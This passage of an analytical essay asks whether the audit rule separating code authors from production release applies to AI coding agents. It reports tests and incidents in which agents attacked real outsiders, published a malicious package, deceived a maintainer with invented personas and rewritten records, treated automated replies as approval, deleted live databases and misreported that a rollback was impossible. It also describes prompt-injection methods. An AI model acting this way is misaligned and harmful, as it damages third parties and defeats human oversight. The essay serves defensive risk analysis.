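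Counting disclosed material weaknesses would not supply the missing number, because companies don't have to publish ordinary control deficiencies, and developer access was often one of these. If 300 of 1,000 companies let a developer change a financial program, and auditors gave 290 of them one of the two lower grades, annual reports would reveal at most ten cases. The disclosures would suggest that at most 1% of the companies had the problem, when the true figure was 30%.

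On the other hand, a count of "IT weaknesses" could overstate how often developer access was the problem. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for managers, gives 13 examples of common IT risks, including former employees who keep their access, faulty data in a new system, and backups that nobody can restore in time. Only one of the 13 deals directly with who can put changes into production. When a company discloses that its IT general controls were ineffective, the reason may be unrelated to its developers.

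Disclosures are also limited evidence of harm. A company with a material weakness may still have published correct accounts, and if it does have to correct its accounts later, the cause may be an accountant's mistake rather than a program change. To measure what developer access costs investors, researchers would have to trace specific misstatements to changes developers had installed themselves. A list of companies with both IT weaknesses and wrong accounts wouldn't be enough, because a badly run company might have both without one causing the other.

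Companies changed their practices, and some staff attributed the change to Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Separation of Duties* (2007), a discussion on a mailing list for users of IBM's midrange computers, one participant wrote that his parent company didn't allow developers direct access to live data. Another blamed Sarbanes-Oxley for such demands. This evidence comes from only one company, and its ban covered more than promoting code to production.

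### Were auditors testing too much?

The main complaint was that companies paid for tests of controls that had little to do with their accounts. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors, many organizations and their auditors tested controls over operating systems as if faults there could easily corrupt the accounts unnoticed. Such a fault more often stops the computer from working, which people notice at once. These tests also took time away from testing the controls that mattered.

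Developer access was an example of the problem. An auditor tested for it, found it, and only then analyzed whether it could do serious harm. If it couldn't, the company had paid for the test, the analysis, and perhaps new staff to install programs, to deal with a risk that was low from the start.

IT Revolution tells a fictional version of this story about John, a security chief. His colleagues sideline him because he insists on controls that neither prevent harm nor help them recover from it, and he regains their respect after he limits his program to the risks that matter. The story suggests how such auditors and security staff looked to the people who worked with them, though as fiction it can't show how much companies wasted.

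The SEC and the PCAOB had recommended since 2005 that auditors work from the top down, starting with the financial statements. Auditing Standard 5 adopted this approach in 2007. Under the current version, AS 2201, the greater the risk of a material weakness in an area, the more attention an auditor should give it.

The Institute of Internal Auditors designed GAIT, short for Guide to the Assessment of IT General Controls Scope based on Risk, to apply the same approach to computers. At the furniture maker, it would work like this:

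1. The company identifies the accounts where a material error could occur, such as revenue, and the controls that should prevent or catch such an error.
2. It identifies which of those controls depend on a computer program. The match between sales and shipments does.
3. It lists the programs that contain these functions, and any others where someone could alter the data and cause a material error unnoticed. It drops the rest, such as the program that publishes the canteen menu.
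4. For each remaining program, it considers changes, operations and security at four levels, which are the program itself, its database, the operating system and the network. That makes 12 questions. Each one asks whether a failure is at least reasonably likely to cause a material error that nobody notices.
5. It chooses controls to test only where the answer is yes, then reviews the whole result for common sense.

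If only eight of the furniture maker's 30 programs affect its accounts, limiting the review to those eight reduces the number of possible questions from 360 to 96. A developer's ability to install a new canteen menu freely, for example, is then no longer a Sarbanes-Oxley problem.

Anna's access would still get attention, because the Institute thought it highly unlikely that a company could ignore changes to the code of a financially important program. But under GAIT, the company assesses the risk before it tests for developer access. If the monthly comparison of revenue with shipments already protects the accounts, the company may decide it doesn't need the ban on developer access as a key control. It could rely instead on approvals and testing, or on a check of what changed.

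This seems a better way to use an auditor's time than starting from a list of developers, but it requires more judgment. People who know the business and people who know the computers have to agree on what could go wrong. They can get it wrong, especially if they assume that nobody would want to commit fraud. GAIT also leaves the choice of controls to other guides, such as COBIT, so a cautious company could complete all five steps and still ask the standard question about developers.

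The method also applies only to financial reporting. Davis Lu's kill switch, for example, might not have changed any figure in Eaton's accounts. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends that managers also discuss such operational risks with the audit committee. Even if the ban on developer access isn't a key control under Section 404, a company may still want it to protect its service or its customers' data.

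### The rule in 2025 and 2026

Auditors still look for developer access. In its November 2025 handbook, KPMG lists inappropriate access to put changes into production as a common risk in managing program changes. KPMG defines access as inappropriate if nobody authorized it or it doesn't fit the person's job. It treats changes that are unapproved or don't work as a separate risk, so a company can't address the access risk just by producing a signed approval for each change.

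KPMG applies this only where there is a reasonable possibility that a risk could stop an automated control from working or corrupt the data. It calls this a low threshold, because "reasonable" means only "more than remote". Where a company can change the code behind an automated control, as with the furniture maker's billing program, KPMG expects it to consider whether the same person holds incompatible jobs.

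The handbook gives settings the same attention as code. In many modern accounting systems, an administrator can change how the program works by changing a setting, without writing any code. If the furniture maker used such a system, someone might be able to switch off the matching of sales to shipments in a few seconds. A company could bar all its developers from production and still let an administrator in the finance department make such a change.

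Companies that buy their software and can't see its code have less to do, but they must still evaluate the supplier's updates before installing them. The handbook also has a chapter on AI and automation, though its basic question about program changes is much the same as the one auditors asked in 2004.

GAO's stricter 2026 manual covers federal systems, not companies' reports under Section 404. For those companies, the separation rule is still the auditors' interpretation of a general law. If a company relies on an automated pipeline of the kind DORA recommends, its auditor will want to know who can change the pipeline. If Anna can, the auditor will have the same question about her account as before.

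## Do the fraud and sabotage rationales apply to coding agents?

An auditor who finds that Anna's account can change the billing program will ask the same questions whether she or a coding agent uses the account. But the rule was meant to guard against people like Milo Bennett and Davis Lu. Each man had a motive, access to the programs, enough knowledge to alter them, and too little fear of punishment to stop him. Only some of these conditions apply to a coding agent.

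### How much of the old insider is left?

Bennett had an overdraft to hide, and Lu had lost some of his responsibilities. A coding agent has no bank account and no grievance in the human sense. If harm always required a motive like Bennett's or Lu's, a company could let agents promote their own work to production without worrying about fraud or sabotage.

However, an agent with no motive of its own can still act against people to complete its task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that some agents it was testing had acted against real people outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they did this to complete their assigned exercise. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that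 nobody wanted.

An agent may even try to obtain money. During a security test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to obtain funds because it needed to buy something to continue. In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding no goal beyond the assigned task in this incident or in three others like it.

This changes the warning signs. Omega could have watched Timothy Lloyd more closely after demoting him, but companies don't demote agents. The nearest equivalent may be a task the agent can't complete as assigned. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, although some of its agents broke them even when they had the instructions they needed. A manager might therefore worry about an agent that has to repair the payroll program but has no permission to change the file containing the fault.

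An agent's opportunity, much like a person's, depends on the logins, files and networks the company provides. The company can control access more tightly for an agent, because it can issue a login for one task and cancel it an hour later. But if the agent runs under Anna's login, it can do whatever she can.

The scarcity of technical skill used to protect companies more than it does now. At USPA, for example, few people had the skill to do what Donald Burleson did. In December 2026 AISI published results from tests of AI agents on a simulated company network with strong defenses. The agents had to take over Windows systems and started without a login to them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took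 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Several conditions made that test easier for the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. Still, a company shouldn't assume that an agent can't work out how its systems fit together.

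Fear of punishment is the part of these rationales that applies least to coding agents. A company can shut an agent down, but that threat doesn't deter the agent the way the threat of dismissal deters an employee. The model's developer can retrain it, which is more like repairing a faulty program than deterring a thief. Anthropic found that more training of this kind reduced one of the faults behind its incidents.

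Being watched may not affect a coding agent the way it affects a person, either. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about possible harm from its actions, it was more likely to report harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests that observation can change what a model reports without making its actions any safer.

The separation rule depends partly on the culprit's fear that a possible accomplice will report them. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts and materials. All of them had the same assignment, so none had a reason to report the others.

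### When a dishonest employee directs the agent

Suppose a bank employee is overdrawn by $334, as Bennett was, and asks a coding agent to leave his account off the overdraft report. The employee has the motive and the fear of punishment, and the agent supplies the skill.

That skill was once scarce, and most of the clerks in AICPA's fraud survey presumably couldn't have altered a program. A clerk with a coding agent doesn't need to know how, though he still needs access to the program. Companies that give agents to staff outside the IT department should therefore expect program fraud to become possible for many more people. The reports from AISI and Anthropic describe tests, not thefts by employees using agents, so they can't show whether this has begun to happen.

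The agent might refuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handles harmful requests, including requests to help commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it can take actions. But an employee can make a dishonest request look legitimate. Banks have good reasons to leave some accounts off a report, such as accounts that exist only for testing. If the employee says his account is one of these, the agent may have no way to find out that it isn't.

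Barring the author of a change from promoting it would help here about as much as it would have helped against Bennett, provided the ban covers the employee as well as the agent. If only the agent is barred, the employee will install the change himself. If both are barred, he has to get the change past an approver, who may ask why the report skips one account.

The rule would still not stop a harmful line of code that the approvers overlook, or a fraud that managers order. Agents could make fraud by managers easier. The managers at Equity Funding needed the help of staff who could have exposed the fraud, and managers with agents would need fewer such staff.

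On the other hand, agents may give a company a new kind of evidence. Bennett could keep his intentions to himself, but an employee who directs an agent has to put at least part of his plan into words. If the company keeps those instructions where he can't edit them, an auditor can compare what he asked the agent to do with what he told the approver. This check works much better against a careless thief than against one who also lies to the agent.

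### When an outsider steers the agent

A coding agent reads a lot of text that its owner didn't write, including bug reports, web pages and other people's code. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in this text, hoping the agent will follow them. For example, a customer's bug report might contain a line telling the agent to send a copy of the payroll file to an outside address. The outsider has a motive to steal the file but relies on the agent's access to get it. The agent is in much the same position as Lena, the invoice clerk who enters a false invoice in good faith.

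In AISI's July test, an attacking AI agent planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the instructions named Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. AISI found no evidence that any of the agent's attempts caused harm.

Models have become better at resisting such attacks. In OpenAI's own tests, its models resisted instructions hidden in outside text 99.79% of the time with Astra, up from 96.23%, which cut failures from 377 to 21 in every 10,000 attempts.

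An outsider can try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may notice the first few hundred. But OpenAI measured resistance with the same kind of automated attacker it used in training, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

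An outsider can also poison a dependency, a package of other people's code that a program relies on. Programmers and agents install these packages routinely, and few people read them first. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, during a security test. The test was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't.

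The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into more of its systems. Anthropic doesn't say whether a coding agent installed any of the 15 copies, but an agent that installs packages could run such code just as a person could.

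The separation rule helps against prompt injection when an outsider wants to change a live program. If he gets an agent to alter the payroll program, the change can't go live until someone approves it, because the agent can't promote its own code. The rule doesn't help if he only wants a copy of the payroll file, because the agent can send that without promoting anything.

The rule offers less protection against a poisoned package. The package can do damage as soon as someone installs it on a development machine, days before anyone considers promoting the code to production. If it does nothing until it reaches production, the release operator may well deliver it there. The operator builds the program from the approved source, which typically contains only the package's name and version, so the approvers could have read every line of the company's own code without seeing the harmful part.

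Keeping live data and passwords away from development is more useful against malicious packages than the ban on promoting code to production. A malicious package can't steal production passwords from a machine that has none. The company can also let agents install only packages that someone has already checked. That could mean a lot of checking, since a modern program may depend on hundreds of packages.

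### When the agent exceeds its instructions

An agent can do harm without anyone directing it to. AISI uses "cheating" to mean taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of AISI's tests. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least sometimes, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked.

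Cheating can be harmless to everyone except the person marking the test. The more serious evidence comes from tests in which agents attacked outsiders, or simulated outsiders:

| Test | Systems involved | Developer's cyber safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests, disclosed in July 2026 | Real, by mistake | Off | Six of 141,006 runs broke into three organizations |
| AISI's July test, reported in August 2026 | Simulated network, with real internet access on purpose | Off | 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs |
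| AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, reported in September 2026 | Simulated | Off | Completed attacks in 29.2% of Astra's runs, 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of GPT-5.5's |

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Anthropic's tests, each model had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

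The models responded differently when they came across real systems:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognized that the company was real and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published the PyPI package. Early in the run it reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, then decided that it was in a simulation.
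- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic later reran the model from earlier points in the test, it usually continued.

The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised this view in September, after studying the incidents more closely and finding a fourth that its first search had missed. It now thought that the models had been reckless about harm and had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. It still found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight.

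AISI's incident in July did involve deception. An agent running Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had never told it to deceive anyone, but it invented people, used one of them to vouch for its code, and rewrote the record of its changes when a bystander warned that the changes were malicious. The project's maintainer refused the code.

### What the counts can and can't show

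Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's 10 in 122 is about one in 12. The roughly 2,000-fold difference doesn't measure how much more dangerous AISI's agents were, because the runs were counted under different conditions. Anthropic included every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and many of those may never have had an open connection. AISI opened the connection deliberately.

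The difference between the models in AISI's test should also be interpreted cautiously. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. But most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent, because some later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. According to The Hacker News, AISI didn't present the figures as a comparison between the models.

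The September simulation gives clearer rates, but its conditions were more artificial. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, which may have pushed it toward unusual solutions. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to state which systems were in scope.

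However, in OpenAI's own simulation, based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out less favorable independent findings, though OpenAI did include some of them in the system card. Both sets of results could be right, because a model could behave better on ordinary coding work and worse when an attack looks like the only way to finish the task.

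In October 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's July attack and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often attacked after agreeing that doing so would be harmful.

Anthropic restarted the same episode many times from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Each replay started with the agent already partway toward the attack, so 83% isn't the chance that a fresh run would go this way. The gap between the models is more informative and suggests that a company's choice of model can matter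 a great deal, although Astra's rates show that newer models aren't always safer.

### Were the tests fair?

A skeptic can say that these agents were doing what the testers had asked. The tests were about breaking into computers, and the testers had removed the filters that normally block such work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described the July incident as AISI accidentally attacking outsiders while running models with their safety filters off. On this view, whoever left the internet connected is mostly at fault.

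The testers concede part of this. AISI says that its design choices enabled the behavior to some degree, and that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI says that the prompt identified which networks were in scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Anthropic thinks similar conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. AISI knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

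Anthropic later found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of its main incidents. The filters for dangerous actions in products such as its coding agent, Claude Code, would have blocked two. A third safeguard, a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI attack because that reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

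The best reply is that the people affected weren't taking part in a test. The owners of the 15 systems hadn't agreed to run a malicious package, and Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the company it attacked. The maintainer whom the Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive was a real person, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI considered this the clearest case it had seen of such behavior without specific instructions. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler took the sensible middle position that they didn't make an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

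Misconfiguration is also a weak excuse when deciding what access to give an agent, because companies often misconfigure things. Eaton left Davis Lu a way into production, and Knight Capital left old code on a server for nine years. A payroll company can't use the tests to estimate how often its agent will misbehave, because nobody there is asking the agent to break into anything. But the tests do show that a false belief or a badly written instruction can cause harm even when the agent has nothing to gain.

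### Would a ban on promotion contain the agent?

AISI's July incident is close to a real test of the separation rule. The agent could propose code to the open-source project but couldn't accept it, so it had to persuade someone else to. It failed because people read the code. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, the project's release process would have passed it on to anyone who downloaded the finished program. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

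The September simulation shows how the same arrangement can fail. Astra again needed a reviewer to approve its code, and in the attacks it completed, it deceived the simulated reviewer. The safety of an agent that can't promote its own code therefore depends on how carefully that code is reviewed.

False identities weaken the rule further, as Clark and Wilson recognized. Unlike a public project, which has to accept strangers, a company can count only approvals from registered employees and prevent agents from creating accounts in its systems.

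The approval also has to come from someone who has considered the request. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A company would have the same problem if its approval system automatically approved requests that nobody had answered within ten minutes.

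A ban on promotion would not have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, because the agents reached other organizations directly over the internet, from a test that was meant to be isolated, without putting code into Anthropic's production systems. A payroll company's agent could likewise attack a supplier from the development system even if it were forbidden to promote anything. To protect against this, the company can limit which networks the agent can reach and monitor what it does while it runs. AISI is adding both safeguards to its own tests.

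## Does the careless-error rationale apply to coding agents?

Carelessness is a more promising reason than fraud or sabotage for applying the separation rule to coding agents, because an agent, like a programmer, can make mistakes without any motive to do harm. It can accidentally damage a live system by writing faulty code that somebody later promotes, or by running a harmful command itself. In the best-known accidents of 2025 and 2026, the agent ran a harmful command directly on production.

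### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online service for writing and running programs. The agent was working in development but could also change the live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent deleted the database anyway, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces.

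The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies were lost, and that Lemkin had told the agent eleven times to leave production alone.

The agent then reported that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. That was wrong, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Because the agent was wrong about the rollback, this explanation also deserves little trust.

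Denying the agent access to live data would have prevented the deletion, whether or not the agent followed Lemkin's instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced much the same remedy, an automatic separation of development and production databases. A ban on promotion wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't promote anything.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost a service for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Standard. One of the Financial Times's sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

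In its published reply, Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 AWS regions, and that no customers had asked about the interruption. It also denied that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon didn't explain in the reply how it had restored the service.

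Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", The Decoder reports. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools received the same permissions as the person using them. According to the text reproduced in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, they also said the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

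Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. That seems right, but it supports the separation rule, which limits the damage one mistake can do, whoever makes it. Amazon has since required peer review for production access. A reviewer who sees the planned command will probably ask why anyone wants to delete a live environment, but if the reviewer only approves access for an afternoon, without seeing the command, the agent could still delete it.

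### PocketOS's database and backups

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task for the company in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system. When the agent's login details didn't match what the system expected, it found another token, a password for programs, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

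PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to Railway had deleted the live database and all the backups stored on the same volume. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

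TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation and that the token worked in production as well as staging. PocketOS started rebuilding its records by hand. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* says the company eventually got the data back, but warns that some details come from the chatbot's account. Most of the other details come from Crane, who had an interest in blaming his suppliers.

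PocketOS had given the agent a task outside production, so the two were nominally separated to some extent. The agent could reach production because a working token was in a file it could read. To enforce the rule, PocketOS would have needed to keep such tokens away from the agent or issue tokens that worked only in staging. Backups stored elsewhere would have made recovery easier, as they would have for Omega after Timothy Lloyd's attack.

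Two less well-documented reports also involve confusion between live and test systems. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and that backups restored only part of the data. In TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, an agent clearing out a test copy deleted 48,218 live files because some folders in the copy were links to the originals. That story is based on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted.

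### Why approving code doesn't stop a command

Suppose the payroll company's agent rewrites the overtime calculation and gets it wrong. The mistake does no harm until someone promotes the new version to production, so a tester and an approver have a chance to find it. But if the agent tries to free disk space by running a command that deletes last year's pay records from the live database, the records are gone before anyone can review the command.

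The following table compares what three controls would have done in each case:

| Control | Replit | AWS | PocketOS | Faulty overtime code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else promotes the agent's code | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps only if someone also checks the code |
| The agent has no working login or token for production | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect |
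| A second person reads each destructive command first | Probably prevents it | Probably prevents it | Probably prevents it | No effect |

A company can require the same approval for planned commands as for code. For example, the agent writes a deletion as a short script, an approver reads it, and an automated pipeline runs it on production. Like dual authorization for administrators, this approval is best reserved for commands that are hard to undo, because an approver who receives 300 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

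An agent can also cause damage through a person. According to *Epistemological Debt* (2026), Amazon said that only one of its incidents in March 2026 involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Taking away the agent's access wouldn't have prevented this, because the engineer was the one who acted.

These accidents don't show that agents are more careless than people, because people delete databases too and reporters are less likely to write about it when they do. Amazon, which sells AI tools, said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

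### What happened when developers doubled their output

Most of the evidence on promoted code comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can read before someone merges them into the shared code. Merging often comes before release, so a merged change may not have reached production.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. By then the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

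AI may not account for the whole increase. When He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate of the gain from using AI was 1.46 times.

The usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

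But even at a constant rate, more changes mean more failures. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. If a hypothetical 2% had been reverts throughout, there would have been 20 among the first 1,000 and 62 among the later 3,100. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

Revert counts also leave out many faults. A developer may fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, or may not notice the fault at all. He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that their measures miss defects and outages.

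The reviewers' work changed much more. Their number grew only 1.5 times, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews with a written comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, but approvals without a comment stayed at about half. An auditor who finds an approval on file therefore has less reason than before to assume that someone read the code carefully.

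Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell across 224 organizations with AI projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by people working with AI received no outside review or comment.

### Is agent-written code more faulty?

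The doubling would matter less if agents made fewer mistakes per change than people do. Studies disagree about whether they do.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted merged pull requests that needed a fix within 30 days. Agents had 74 out of 2,012 (3.7%), and people had 95 out of 4,063 (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39.

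*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects until May 2026. Overall, agents' code needed about as much later work as people's, but its rate of corrective work was 46% higher. Agents' code tended to need more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review.

Agents did better than people in other studies. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) looked for changes that might stop other code from working, and found them in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined files in which people had fixed bugs and checked who had last changed each file before the fix. It was Claude Code only a third as often as its share of the work would predict. But this method counts only bugs that people fixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that about 70% of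 the fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent, so the method could miss many of the agents' mistakes.

Revert rates also vary by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 6.1% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex were followed by a revert within 90 days, compared with 14.5% of those from the agent Devin and 11.5% of those from people. Three other agents didn't differ measurably from people. The count apparently includes any revert that touched the file a pull request had changed most, so some of the reverts may have undone somebody else's work. People may also have given the agents different kinds of tasks.

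*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the methods of five earlier studies to one set of data. In each case, changing one choice of method altered the result. For example, Xia and Miller's finding about corrections depended on which later changes counted as corrections. Much of the data behind these studies also comes from 2025, so it is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

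*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful result for a company with strict checks. The researchers, from Google, studied 3.52 million changes at a large technology company, presumably their own. AI-generated C++ changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, and reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that had to be resolved before merging. But developers reverted the AI-generated changes only about 0.9 times as often.

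This suggests that AI-generated code started with more faults and that tests and reviewers removed them. The AI-generated changes were also larger, with a median of 89 lines against 33, so reviewers had more to read. The figures include code from autocompletion as well as from agents. They support careful checks before release, but not the requirement that a separate person deploy the code.

### Twice as many changes for the same reviewer

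A hypothetical company makes 100 changes a week, and 2% of them contain a fault that would cause a failure in production. With no reviewer, it has two failures a week. If agents double the number of changes and the fault rate stays the same, it has four.

A reviewer who catches half of the faults in the changes he reads lets two failures a week through if he can keep up with all 200 changes. If he only has time to read 100 properly and approves the rest unread, he sees on average two of the four faulty changes and catches one, so three get through.

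| Assumed arrangement | Changes a week | Faulty changes | Faults caught | Failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No reviewer | 200 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reviewer reads everything | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewer reads everything | 200 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewer has time for only 100 | 200 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Because the overloaded reviewer now catches 25% of faults instead of 50%, doubling the changes triples the failures from one a week to three. To get back to one, the agents' fault rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.67%, a third of the rate of the people they replaced.

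He and colleagues found an increase in silent approvals, which looks like this kind of overload, but they didn't measure how many faults the reviewers caught. Automated reviewers may have partly made up for any drop in human scrutiny.

A falling failure rate can also be misleading. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) describes a simulated team whose failure rate fell mostly because it released more often, in smaller batches. The number of failed releases per week fell by only 5%. The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, but at any company, more frequent releases can lower the percentage that fail without much reducing the number of failures, so managers should also count failures per week.

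### The case for letting agents release their own code

A capable agent may test its work more thoroughly than a person would, because it can run every test after every edit, including the tedious ones a programmer might skip. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a program written entirely by AI and found that the code Claude generated contained errors in 3.8% of instances. The tests exposed these errors before Claude committed the code.

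This evidence is limited because it counts only the errors that tests revealed. Another 7.6% of the instances had errors in the tests. If an agent misunderstands the overtime policy, it may write the wrong calculation and then a test that expects the wrong answer. A person who reads the policy independently could find that mistake.

Delaying changes also does harm. If 40 warehouse workers each lose $15 a week to the overtime fault, they lose $600 in total for every week the correction waits for approval. One large company used to block all changes during the holiday season, according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026). This lowered the risk of outages but made developers less productive, and the company has since moved toward judging changes by their risk.

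*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) describes a model built at Amazon's Prime Video that flagged 83% of risky changes on average across two datasets. A company could use such a model to let agents release low-risk changes and hold the rest for a person.

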